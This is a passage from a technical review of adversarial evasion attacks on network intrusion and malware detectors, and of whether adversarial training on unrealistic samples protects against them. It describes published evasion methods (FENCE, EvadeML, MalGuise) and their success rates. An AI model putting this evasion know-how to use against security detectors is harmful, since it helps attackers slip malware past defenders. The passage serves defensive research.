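The premise about access to the feature vector is the hardest to dispute. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the journal version of the 2020 paper, accept that assuming direct access to a detector's input "may be unreasonable". They also say that building traffic by hand to match a given feature vector is intractable. They suggest that attackers could use commercial traffic generators, such as the one that produced the attacks in UNSW-NB15, but did not test this. No generator, however, can produce a flow whose mean packet size exceeds its maximum packet size.

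They do describe one attacker who could use impossible vectors. This attacker has access to the detector's input and wants to trigger so many false alarms that the detector's operators stop trusting it. But this attacker is not trying to evade detection, and anyone with that much access would hardly need to disguise an attack.

An impossible feature vector might still guide an attacker. If raising the mean packet size in a record lowers the detector's score, an attacker could try sending larger packets. Success depends on whether a possible record near the impossible one also evades detection, which some experiments have tested.

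### Minimum and maximum shares of impossible samples

Violation rates depend on the rules chosen, so it matters whether those rules are too lax or too strict. In their 2021 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues call a set of rules sound if it accepts only possible records, and complete if it accepts every possible record.

A complete constraint set rejects only impossible samples, so its violation rate is a lower bound on the share of samples that are impossible. A sound set rejects every impossible sample, so its violation rate is an upper bound. If an attack produces 1,000 evasive samples, of which a complete set rejects 300 and a sound set rejects 900, then between 30% and 90% of the samples are impossible.

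To show that many successful evasions are impossible, a critic needs only a lower bound on the share that are. A few exact equalities between features can provide one, as long as the exporter calculates the features correctly. The eight checks by Espindola and colleagues are close to exact equalities, so their violation rates of 98.5% or more among successful changes to volume features are strong evidence. The rules that Sheatsley and colleagues learned from data can reject possible samples and accept impossible ones, so the true share of impossible samples could be higher or lower than their 82%. The same rules rejected far fewer samples from their own attack, which changes one feature at a time. The claim that many successes are impossible is therefore well supported for attacks that change many related features independently, but not for every attack.

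### How many successes remain

Let s be an attack's success rate and v the share of its successes that are impossible. Without the impossible samples, the success rate is

s × (1 − v)

In the experiment by Espindola and colleagues, discarding records that failed a check lowered the success rate of the fast gradient sign method from 61% to 60% when it changed only timing features. When PGD changed only volume features, its success rate fell from 81% to one record out of 4,788.

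How many realizable samples a study needs depends on its claim. A single one is enough to show that evasion is possible, but it cannot support a claim that most attacks would get through.

The calculation also has a serious weakness, because these attacks never looked for possible records and any that remain are there by luck. An attacker who knew the rules would search among possible records from the start and might find far more. A critic therefore has to show that attacks designed to obey the rules also fail, but several of those attacks have succeeded.

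### Over 95% success under protocol rules

In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues expected network data to be harder to attack than images. They compared two intrusion datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, with photographs of traffic signs and images of handwritten digits.

Their rules for the network data are based on the protocol. They allow a protocol to be combined with another feature if at least one training record combines the two. After they converted each category into yes-or-no features, NSL-KDD had 123 features. TCP records could use 112 of them, UDP records 27 and ICMP records 29.

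The attack, a modified version of JSMA, changes the most influential feature at each step and then adjusts the record to follow protocol rules. In one example, it changes the service of a UDP flow to FTP, a file-transfer service that runs over TCP. It then switches the flow to TCP and zeroes any features that TCP flows cannot use. The attack stops when the detector labels the record benign.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, the attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of the attacked records in NSL-KDD and all of those in UNSW-NB15, compared with 94% to 100% of images. One run on NSL-KDD changed an average of only about four of the 123 features. It disguised every denial-of-service record but only 3.99% of the records in which someone with an ordinary user account gains full control of a computer. Such account-takeover records must have made up less than 2% of the attacked records,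 because the overall success rate was 99%.

The detector in that run was also weak, missing 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious test records (39%) before any were altered. The success rate excludes these records, so it is comparable to the attack success rate defined in the first section. An attacker with less knowledge would do worse. Samples designed for one NSL-KDD detector evaded similar detectors trained on other parts of the data 51% to 93% of the time, and evaded decision trees 25% to 41% of the time.

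These results show that the protocol rules did not prevent evasion. The altered records may still have been impossible, though, because the rules relate other features to the protocol but not directly to each other. For example, NSL-KDD records the share of recent connections that went to the same service and the share that went to different services. Sheatsley and colleagues mention that one is the inverse of the other, but none of their rules keeps the two consistent.

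The switch to IRC is also doubtful because a record of a flood against a web server no longer describes an attack on that server if it is edited to list a chat service. Sheatsley and colleagues required altered flows to keep their attack behaviour but considered this hard to verify, especially for old datasets. They therefore tested whether evasion was still possible with some features fixed, in case those features were essential to the attack.

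They chose the fixed features at random and tried 55,723 combinations on 317 records that the detector had classified with high confidence. The average success rate began to decline when the attacker could change only about 12 of the 41 original features, and was slightly below 50% with five. This average is hard to apply to a real attacker, because the features that a real attacker can safely change are not a random set. Most sets of five might work about half the time, or half of the sets might nearly always work and the rest never.

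### FENCE and the nearest possible record

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) provided a stronger test, using a method that keeps numerical features consistent throughout the attack. The method groups features that depend on one another into families. At each step, it finds the feature that most influences the score. If that feature belongs to a family, it changes one representative member, such as the number of packets sent, and recalculates the others. If the result is too far from the original record, the method halves the change and tries again.

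Chernikova and Oprea tested evasion on recorded traffic from a university network that included a botnet called Neris. The detector's 756 features summarised each computer's connections by port over one minute. The attacker controlled the server at the other end and could only add traffic, which makes the test more realistic than most. They trained the detector on two recordings of the botnet and tested it on a third, where it detected 397 of 407 malicious examples. The attack succeeded 99% of the time when it could change a record's features by a Euclidean distance of up to 16. At distance limits above 10, it never needed to add more than 12 connections.

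The other test used a company's private data on web domains that its computers had contacted. The detector used 89 features, and the attacker could change 31 of them. The table shows the results with a distance limit of 20 on 412 malicious domains that the detector had recognised.

| Attack | Feature dependencies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | ignored | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner, with samples repaired afterwards | restored at the end | 0.5% (2 of 412) |
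| FENCE, main version | kept at every step | 98.3% |
| FENCE, alternative objective | kept at every step | 79% |

(The paper prints 0.005% for the repaired samples, but 2 out of 412 is about 0.5%.)

The second row directly tests whether an impossible sample has a possible neighbour that also evades. The neighbours found by the repair almost never did. Yet the last two rows show that records satisfying the same dependencies could evade for most of the same domains, so the repair was searching in the wrong place.

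A toy detector shows how this can happen. Suppose it raises an alert unless the mean packet size is at least 270 bytes and the total is at most 1,050 bytes. The four-packet flow, with a mean of 250 and a total of 1,000, triggers an alert. Changing only the mean to 280 avoids the alert, but the record is impossible, because four packets with that mean total 1,120 bytes. Correcting the total brings the alert back. But three packets of 300, 300 and 400 bytes have a total of 1,000 and a mean of about 333, so this real flow evades. (The attacker would still have to fit the attack into three packets.)

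Repair does not always reduce evasion so much. When Zaro restored eight equalities in altered flows, a small neural network still missed nearly as many of the flows as it had before the repair. The outcome depends on how far the repair moves the sample and how sensitive the detector is to the features that change.

FENCE's own samples may not be realizable either. In one altered record from the domain test, the age of the domain's registration rose from 349 to 3,616. If the feature counts days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge that this change is costly and that the method could instead keep the age fixed. They had no access to the underlying web traffic, so they could not have checked the records against it.

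The botnet test produced connection logs rather than live traffic. In the published example, the added connections send data over TCP but receive nothing in return, although TCP normally sends data only after the other side has answered. The genuine logs include a similar entry, possibly because the recording missed one direction of the traffic. The added connections therefore resemble recorded data, but it is unclear how malware would produce them.

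High success rates under detailed rules are still strong evidence against the premise that few attacks succeed once constraints are applied. The caveats concern whether an attacker could produce the traffic, which only tests on real objects can settle. The Android experiments described earlier produced real apps that evaded detection, although a later re-test found that many of them did not work properly.

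### Large drops after a repair

Alhussien and colleagues found that constraints had much larger effects. They ran attacks on UNSW-NB15 and on IoT-23, a dataset of traffic from smart devices, before and after imposing the four categories of constraint described earlier. Their neural network classified 95% of the unaltered flows correctly.

Some of the drops in success rate support the critic. When any wrong label counted as a success, the Carlini and Wagner attack's success rate on UNSW-NB15 fell from 99.30% to 42.20%. The rate for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels, fell from nearly 100% to at most 0.001%. That last figure may be a misprint, since one success among the 8,916 test flows would already be 0.011%. The paper sometimes mixes fractions and percentages, so the true figure could be 0.1%. On IoT-23, DeepFool's success rate fell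 less, from 95.15% to 34.36%, or from 96.38% to 39.20% when the aim was to make attacks look benign.

The constraints hardly changed the results of ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the detector. But ZOO was already weak, with a best result of 20.4% on UNSW-NB15, and its main target was a decision tree instead of the neural network. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether constraints would stop a strong attacker without access to the model.

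The large drops are hard to interpret because Alhussien and colleagues adjusted the samples to satisfy the constraints only after the attack had finished, and did not resume the attack afterwards. In the FENCE experiment, a similar repair left 2 successes out of 412, while a search that obeyed the dependencies throughout succeeded 98.3% of the time. The drop for DeepFool may therefore show only that its samples had barely crossed the decision boundary, so the adjustment could easily move them back.

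The repair was also incomplete, leaving only 75.85% of the Carlini and Wagner samples and 80.88% of the DeepFool samples valid. If the first figure applies to the same samples as the 42.20% success rate, up to 24.15 percentage points of that rate could come from invalid samples. The share of all samples that were both valid and successful would then be between about 18% and 42%.

Alhussien and colleagues also ran JSMA on UNSW-NB15 under their own rules and compared their results with those in the 2020 paper by Sheatsley and colleagues. They report a lower success rate and conclude that their constraints made the model more robust. But stricter rules leave the detector unchanged and only affect which samples the experimenter accepts.

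One likely reason for the difference is that Alhussien and colleagues fix the protocol, service and connection state, which would rule out the switch to IRC seen in nearly all of the 2020 samples for NSL-KDD. This restriction is sensible if the attack must reach a particular service. However, some of their other rules reject genuine traffic, as described earlier, so part of the drop could come from excluding records that could occur in practice.

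### Why the 2020 and 2021 papers seem to disagree

In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints "do not appear to make a domain robust". A year later, much of the same group wrote that "constraints add robustness". The two papers tested different things:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Network data | NSL-KDD with all 41 original features, and UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD with 11 features |
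| Other data | Images | Phishing websites |
| Rules for NSL-KDD | Which features each protocol may use | 5,330 learned rules that connect all 11 features |
| Limits for each type of attack | None in the main test | Values already seen for that type |
| Main attacks | Modified JSMA, which changes few features | PGD, which can change every feature, and a new attack that changes few |
| When the rules apply | At every step | After the attack, by repairing its samples |
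| Attacker's aim | Make malicious records look benign | Cause any wrong label |
| Measure | Share of attempted records labelled benign | Accuracy, with unrepaired samples counted as correctly classified |

The rules explain part of the difference. Under the 2020 rules, once a record's protocol is fixed, the attacker can change its remaining features almost independently. The 2021 rules connect every feature to the others, so correcting one value can break another rule. This is why the group found small, isolated regions of valid points in 2021 when it tried to enforce those rules at every step.

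The choice of attack matters too. The largest gain in the 2021 paper comes from PGD on phishing websites, not from network traffic, and much of it may be due to how Sheatsley and colleagues counted unrepaired samples. They could repair nearly all the samples from their new attack, which, like the 2020 attack, borrows from JSMA. They suggest that attacks that change few features may suit constrained data better.

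The two papers are therefore mostly compatible. Attackers who change a few features can often satisfy the rules, while PGD breaks many of them and cannot always recover. The papers cannot show how much each difference contributed, because the data, rules, attacks and measures all changed at once. A cleaner test would run the 2020 attack under the 2021 rules on the same 11 features and report evasion and invalid samples separately.

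In the closest published comparison, a phishing experiment by Ben-Tov and colleagues, a stronger attack succeeded far more often under rules learned by the same method. The neural networks differed, but the result suggests that some of the apparent robustness came from the weaker attack. The figures in the 2021 paper that suggest few realistic evasions remain are therefore its least certain.

### When small changes understate the danger

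According to the four-premise argument, published success rates are too high, but some may be too low. Many experiments limit how far an altered record can be from the original. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that real attackers have little reason to stay within such a limit.

The FENCE botnet test shows how much the limit can matter. Chernikova and Oprea measured the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious example higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

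| Distance allowed | Probability that the malicious example scores higher |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.12 |

An experimenter who stopped at a distance of 8 could have concluded that the detector was nearly unaffected. At a distance of 12, the detector usually scored the malicious examples lower than the benign ones. The attacker does the same kind of work at both distances, adding ordinary-looking connections.

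Allowing a larger distance could even make the attack simpler, so distance was a poor measure of effort here. Under tighter limits, the attack could not add enough traffic on a single port and sometimes had to spread smaller changes over three. Above a distance of 12, it needed to alter the traffic on only one.

Attackers can change their traffic even more by carrying out the attack in a different way. In the password-guessing tests by Verkerken and colleagues, most detectors missed a variant whose traffic differed from their training data, with no limit on the size of the difference. Such traffic is possible because a computer actually sent it.

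Raising the distance limit is useful only alongside rules that keep the features consistent, because without them a larger limit admits more impossible records. But removing impossible records while keeping an arbitrary distance limit can make the measured success rate lower than a real attacker's, because the limit may still exclude changes the attacker could make.

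## Whether training on unrealistic samples protects against real attacks

A feature vector that no program or traffic could produce is poor evidence of what attackers can do, but it may still be useful for training. Adversarial training adds altered malicious inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data so that the classifier learns to recognise them. These inputs need not be realistic if training on them also teaches the classifier to recognise real altered programs.

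In its usual form, the method looks for the classifier settings θ that minimise the average, over all training inputs, of

max over x′ in S(x) of loss(θ, x′, y)

In this formula, x is an input, y is its correct label, S(x) is the set of alterations the experimenter allows, and the loss measures how wrong the classifier is. The inner step finds the most damaging alteration in S(x), and the outer step adjusts θ so that the classifier labels the altered input correctly. Including impossible vectors in S(x) may reduce accuracy somewhat, but leaving out possible ones is more serious because the classifier then gets no training against real attacks outside S(x).

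Training on an impossible vector may not protect against a real attack, even when the two are close. Suppose a detector treats a large maximum packet size as a sign of benign traffic. An experimenter trains it on a copy of the four-packet record in which only the maximum has changed, from 400 to 500. The detector may learn to rely less on the maximum, which would also help against a sender who really enlarges the last packet to 500 bytes. Or it may learn that a maximum of 500 with a variance of 12,500 is malicious, which would not help against that sender, whose flow has a variance of 21,875.

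### PDF malware and conserved features

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) is an early test of whether such training carries over to real files. It hardened four detectors of malicious PDFs. Two, SL2013 and Hidost, record which structural paths a file contains. A structural path is a chain of references from one object in the PDF to another. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata, such as the file's size and how often certain keywords occur. One version uses the numeric values, and the other reduces each feature to yes or no.

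The real attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, guided by the detector's score. It runs the altered files in a sandbox to check that they still behave maliciously. Tong and colleagues retrained detectors on EvadeML's files and, separately, on feature vectors that they had altered directly. Their simulated attacker in feature space looked for the vector x′ that minimised

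f(x′) + λ × Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

where f is the detector's score and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original vector x. They then ran EvadeML against each hardened detector, starting from 100 malicious test files. The table shows the share of these files for which EvadeML failed.

| Detector | No hardening | Trained on EvadeML's files | Trained in feature space | Feature space, conserved features fixed |
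|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 96% | 100% | not tested |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary feature-space training helped SL2013 and Hidost considerably, but EvadeML still evaded them with 38 and 30 of the 100 files, respectively. After the detectors were trained on real altered files, EvadeML succeeded with only 4 and 2. For the numerical version of PDFRate, feature-space training worked at least as well as training on real files. The yes-or-no version resisted EvadeML even before either kind of training, so its results can't be used to tell which kind is better.

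The last column relies on conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without losing the malicious function. For example, a PDF that attacks through an embedded script needs the object that holds the script, so the structural path to that object is a conserved feature. Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for yes-or-no features, and their algorithm identified 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features, 7 of Hidost's 961 and 4 of PDFRate's 135. They then repeated the feature-space training with every conserved feature fixed at its original value.

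Fixing eight of the more than 6,000 features probably helps because it keeps the labels correct. Without the rule, the simulated attacker can delete the script from the feature vector, and the experimenter then trains the detector to classify a vector that describes a harmless file as malicious. Catillo and colleagues warned of a similar distortion in altered records of network floods. Correct labels would also explain why SL2013 detected much more malware at low false-positive rates when its training kept the conserved features fixed. Fixing so few features hardly makes the vectors realistic, since the attacker can still combine the others in impossible ways.

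Resistance to attack can depend heavily on which conserved features are fixed. An expert would naturally pick the ones that involve JavaScript. Fixing only those raised SL2013's resistance to 100% but left Hidost's at 53%, worse than fixing no features at all. Standard statistics cannot replace the algorithm either. When Tong and colleagues used a common method to select the eight features that best separated malicious from benign files, only three were conserved. Many benign files also have the conserved features, while some of the features most useful for telling the files apart, such as whether a PDF names an author, are easy to change.

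Conserved features alone make a poor detector. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features resisted EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of malicious files at a setting that flagged 4% of benign ones.

### Resistance to attacks absent from training

Training on EvadeML's files did not reliably protect detectors against different attacks. Tong and colleagues tried other attacks on the hardened detectors, including MalGAN, a neural network that evades detectors by adding features to a malicious feature vector. Most of the detectors that resisted EvadeML failed against MalGAN every time, but the detectors trained in feature space with conserved features fixed always resisted it.

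The MalGAN test favours feature-space training, because MalGAN also works on feature vectors and Tong and colleagues did not build the corresponding PDFs. Another test used real files and exploited a fault in the software that extracts PDFRate's features. The numerical version of PDFRate resisted this attack only 30% of the time after training on EvadeML's files, but 100% of the time after feature-space training.

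EvadeML's training files all came from 40 original PDFs and one attack program, so the detectors may have learned patterns specific to that program. The feature-space attacker could make a wider range of changes, many of them impossible in a real PDF, and some of these changes apparently covered attacks that EvadeML did not generate. Training on realistic samples therefore does not guarantee protection against other realistic attacks.

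### Three domains, three outcomes

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether training on unrealistic samples, which are easier to generate, can replace training on realistic ones in three domains. For text classifiers, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, which keeps related features consistent. For Windows malware, the unrealistic attack was again PGD and the realistic one was AIMED, which alters the program file and checks in a sandbox that it still works.

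The table shows the share of realistic adversarial samples that each model classified correctly.

| Data | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic samples | Trained on realistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
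| Virut botnet | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives 99.70% for the best botnet result.)

For text, training on unrealistic samples gave between about an eighth and a third of the improvement that realistic samples gave. For botnet traffic, unrealistic samples protected the model just as well as realistic ones and harmed ordinary detection less. On the Virut data, the probability that the model scores a random malicious example above a random benign one fell from 0.80 to 0.79 after training with PGD, which produces unrealistic samples, and to 0.72 after training with FENCE, which produces realistic ones. For malware, PGD samples gave almost no protection.

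Producing more unrealistic samples did not help when Dyrmishi and colleagues quadrupled the number for text and malware. Resistance to attacks never reached the level that realistic samples had provided. They conclude that if unrealistic samples do not help on a small scale, more computation will not change that. Two domains are a narrow basis for such a general rule, but neither showed any sign of a delayed benefit.

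Whether the training samples satisfied the feature constraints did not determine how well they protected a model. None of the PGD botnet samples satisfied the constraints set by Dyrmishi and colleagues, yet training on them protected the model fully against FENCE. In the malware test, the researchers also trained a model on samples from MoEvA2, all of which satisfied the constraints. That model classified 75.75% of AIMED's files correctly, slightly fewer than the model with no hardening.

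#### Direction and distance

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by where the altered samples end up. They measure direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two attacks move an input in the same direction and 0 if the directions are at right angles. They also calculate what they call aggressiveness:

distance from the original to the altered sample / distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class

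For malware, the average similarity between PGD's and AIMED's changes was 0.39, and their average aggressiveness was 0.02 and 42.26. Training on tiny changes in one direction did not prepare the model for large changes in another. (The paper prints a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2. These are probably swapped, in which case a few extreme files may account for most of AIMED's average.)

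The measures explain the other results less well. Similarity was 0.89 for film reviews, where unrealistic training helped only a little, and 0.88 for the Neris botnet, where it protected completely. FENCE was also about four times as aggressive as PGD on the Neris data. To account for this, Dyrmishi and colleagues note that misspellings produced a narrower range of samples than synonyms, and that PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, a count of bytes sent on one port. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers found them after seeing the results and did not test whether they predict the outcome on new data.

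The botnet experiment also does not show that PGD training would stop an attacker who sends real traffic, because FENCE, like PGD, edits feature vectors and uses gradients. The malware test compared small unrealistic changes with large realistic ones, so size alone could explain much of the difference.

### Retraining on samples that satisfy the rules

In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues tried retraining on samples that satisfy the known relationships between features. They used two attacks, C-PGD and MoEvA2. C-PGD follows gradients like PGD but adds a penalty for violating those relationships. MoEvA2 doesn't use gradients. It keeps a collection of altered records and repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones.

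They retrained models on samples from MoEvA2 and then attacked them again, allowing changes four times as large as in training. The table shows the success rates, counting only samples that satisfied the rules.

| Data | Model | Attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | Neural network | C-PGD | 9.85% | 2.70% |
| Loan applications | Neural network | MoEvA2 | 97.48% | 85.20% |
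| Botnet traffic | Neural network | MoEvA2 | 100% | 0.80% |
| Loan applications | Random forest | MoEvA2 | 41.51% | 3.90% |
| Botnet traffic | Random forest | MoEvA2 | 5.41% | 4.67% |
| Windows malware | Random forest | MoEvA2 | 39.30% | 37.69% |
| Phishing addresses | Random forest | MoEvA2 | 31.89% | 22.14% |

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that retraining remains an effective defence against constrained attacks. This holds for the botnet network, where retraining cut MoEvA2's successes to about three of 389 flows, but it is hard to accept for the loan network, which MoEvA2 still fooled 85.20% of the time. C-PGD fooled the retrained loan network only 2.70% of the time, but it had rarely succeeded before retraining either. An experimenter who tested only C-PGD could have concluded that the loan network was safe.

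A similar mistake is possible with botnet traffic. Before any retraining, the gradient-based attack C-PGD never succeeded against the botnet-detection network, while MoEvA2, which does not use gradients, always did. Dyrmishi and colleagues found complete protection against FENCE, which is also gradient-based, so their result would be more convincing if it also held against an attack that does not use gradients.

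In the malware row, retraining a random forest on MoEvA2's samples barely protected it against MoEvA2 itself. It is therefore unsurprising that, in their other result, such samples did not protect a similar model against AIMED. That failure may have less to do with realism than with how this kind of model learns from the samples.

Simonetto and colleagues also proposed a defence that gives the classifier extra features, each recording whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average. An attacker who edits the vector must keep the extra features consistent with the originals, which makes the search harder. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network and from 100% to 0% on the botnet network. But when an attacker alters a real object, feature extraction calculates the new features correctly, so they do not rule out any change to the object. C-PGD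 failed because it could not satisfy the added constraints, a problem this attacker would not have. The defence may still help if the extra features lead the classifier to better decisions.

### Hardening studies since 2025

Most of the experiments above are several years old, and newer ones have not settled the question. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) says that adversarial training's ability to strengthen weak areas without harming ordinary detection is still under-explored.

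For network intrusion, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025), in *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, call hardening with feature-space samples "questionable", especially when the attacker changes traffic before feature extraction. They present this view as an intuition and call for more basic research on protection against problem-space attacks. They tested the fast gradient sign method and a problem-space attack on normal and denial-of-service traffic from a controlled network. Their view does not contradict the favourable botnet result, because FENCE did not change traffic before feature extraction.

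#### Malware that changes every month

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) compared the two kinds of training directly by hardening a Windows malware detector that adapts each month to new malware. The detector receives each program as an image and trains on older files from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled files from the latest month. The feature-space attack, PGD, changed the pixels without regard to whether a program could produce them. The other attack, MalGuise, altered the program itself in ways designed to preserve its function.

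| Hardening | PGD success rate | MalGuise success rate | Unaltered malware detected | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| PGD, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

(The PGD figures are for the larger of two limits on pixel changes, and the second row shows a detector trained at that limit.)

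Neither kind of training reliably protected against the other attack. MalGuise's success rate fell from 12.9% to 10.2% after PGD training, but this drop is well within the variation between months, and several other versions of PGD training made MalGuise slightly more successful. However, MalGuise rarely evaded the original detector, which left little room for improvement. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector, where any benefit from PGD training would be easier to see.

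The last row shows that training on realistic samples can also do harm. Altering the old files as well as the new ones lowered MalGuise's success rate by another 1.9 percentage points, but the detector then missed more than two thirds of unaltered malware. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes that were specific to individual old programs, from which the detector learned nothing about new ones. Their method also replaced the original malware with the altered versions, so the detector trained on fewer unaltered examples. Keeping both might have reduced the harm.

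Li and colleagues suggest running two detectors, each hardened against one attack, and raising an alert if either flags a file. An attacker would then have to evade both. The drawback is more false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of benign files, the pair will flag between 1% and 2%.

#### Realistic samples from a stronger attack

Samples from two attacks that use the same kinds of change can also differ in value as training data. *REPLICANT* describes a program that learns by trial and error which pieces of code from benign Android apps to add to malware. Its developers hardened detectors over 15 rounds, each time training a new attacker against the current detector and adding every sample that evaded it to the training data.

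Training a detector on REPLICANT's samples kept the success rates of two attacks with full knowledge of the detector below 17%. The attacks were REPLICANT itself and one from Pierazzi and colleagues. Detectors trained on samples from the second attack were more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. Both attacks drew on the same pieces of code, so the advantage must have come from how they searched for samples. REPLICANT's developers credit the variety of its samples, which forced the detector to resist many versions of each malicious app.

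The protection weakened when the attacker could add code that the defender had not used in training. It is also less certain than the word "realistic" implies that the result applies to real apps, because the experiment calculated in advance how each addition would change the features. The re-test by Scano and colleagues showed that this method was unreliable for a similar attack.

### Whether network detectors need this defence

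In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy argue that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient-based attacks outweigh their small benefit to a NIDS, because outsiders cannot obtain its gradients. They also claim that a well-designed small network makes these defences unnecessary.

They tested about 2,200 combinations of network size, number of features and other design choices on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data. Their preferred detector has one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU, a function that outputs zero for any negative input. Without hardening, the attacks flipped fewer than 30% of its correct decisions when they could change each feature by half a standard deviation. Two deeper ReLU networks that used all 123 features had adversarial training, but the attacks still flipped more than 50% of one's correct decisions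 and more than 60% of the other's. The small network trained in about eight seconds and had an F1 score of 0.995 on unaltered traffic.

The networks compared differ in depth and number of features as well as in training, so the comparison does not show that adversarial training is useless. A small network with adversarial training might have done better still. The researchers also attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, in which its zeros hide the direction an attack should take. An attack that does not need gradients may still find that direction, as MoEvA2 did on the botnet network that C-PGD could not fool.

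Their argument about cost is stronger, but it also undermines their result. If gradient-based attacks are not a practical threat to a NIDS, resistance to them is weak evidence of security, whether it comes from training or from a smaller network. Blind changes to traffic and different ways of carrying out an attack are more plausible threats, and this experiment tested neither. Using fewer features could still help against those threats if the remaining features are hard to alter, as elShehaby and Matrawy proposed in their earlier work.

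### What realistic samples cost

In the experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, FENCE took 0.95 seconds to generate each botnet sample, about eight times as long as PGD, but its samples offered no extra protection. For malware, AIMED took 45.3 seconds per sample, 22,650 times as long as PGD, because it had to alter programs and run them. Generating the 1,500 samples for the malware test one at a time would therefore take AIMED about 19 hours and PGD about three seconds. The extra time was clearly worthwhile, because training on AIMED's samples raised the share of AIMED's files that the model recognised by 19 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for training on PGD's.

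Besides computing time, generating realistic samples requires someone to write the program that alters real objects. Malware experiments also need an isolated system so that the samples do not infect anything. Training on the altered samples can be slow too. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that adversarial training cut attack success from 90% to 5% in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, but that such training typically takes 8 to 12 times as long as usual.

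Training on unrealistic samples also carries risk. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) cites earlier findings that careless adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to other kinds of change. A defender who trains on unrealistic samples still needs some realistic ones to test whether the training worked.

Testing a model on realistic samples can take much less time than training it on them. AIMED could produce 100 test samples in about 75 minutes. If a model recognised 76 of them, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish it from a model that recognises 95%. The defender could then train on realistic samples only if training on unrealistic ones had failed.

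Adversarial samples have to be generated again whenever the detector changes. *REPLICANT* reports that routine retraining on new malware restored accuracy but weakened the hardening unless new adversarial samples were added each time. The extra computation can be manageable if the samples come only from recent malware. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, generating them took about half an hour a month with 30 parallel processes, compared with almost 18 hours for the older files.
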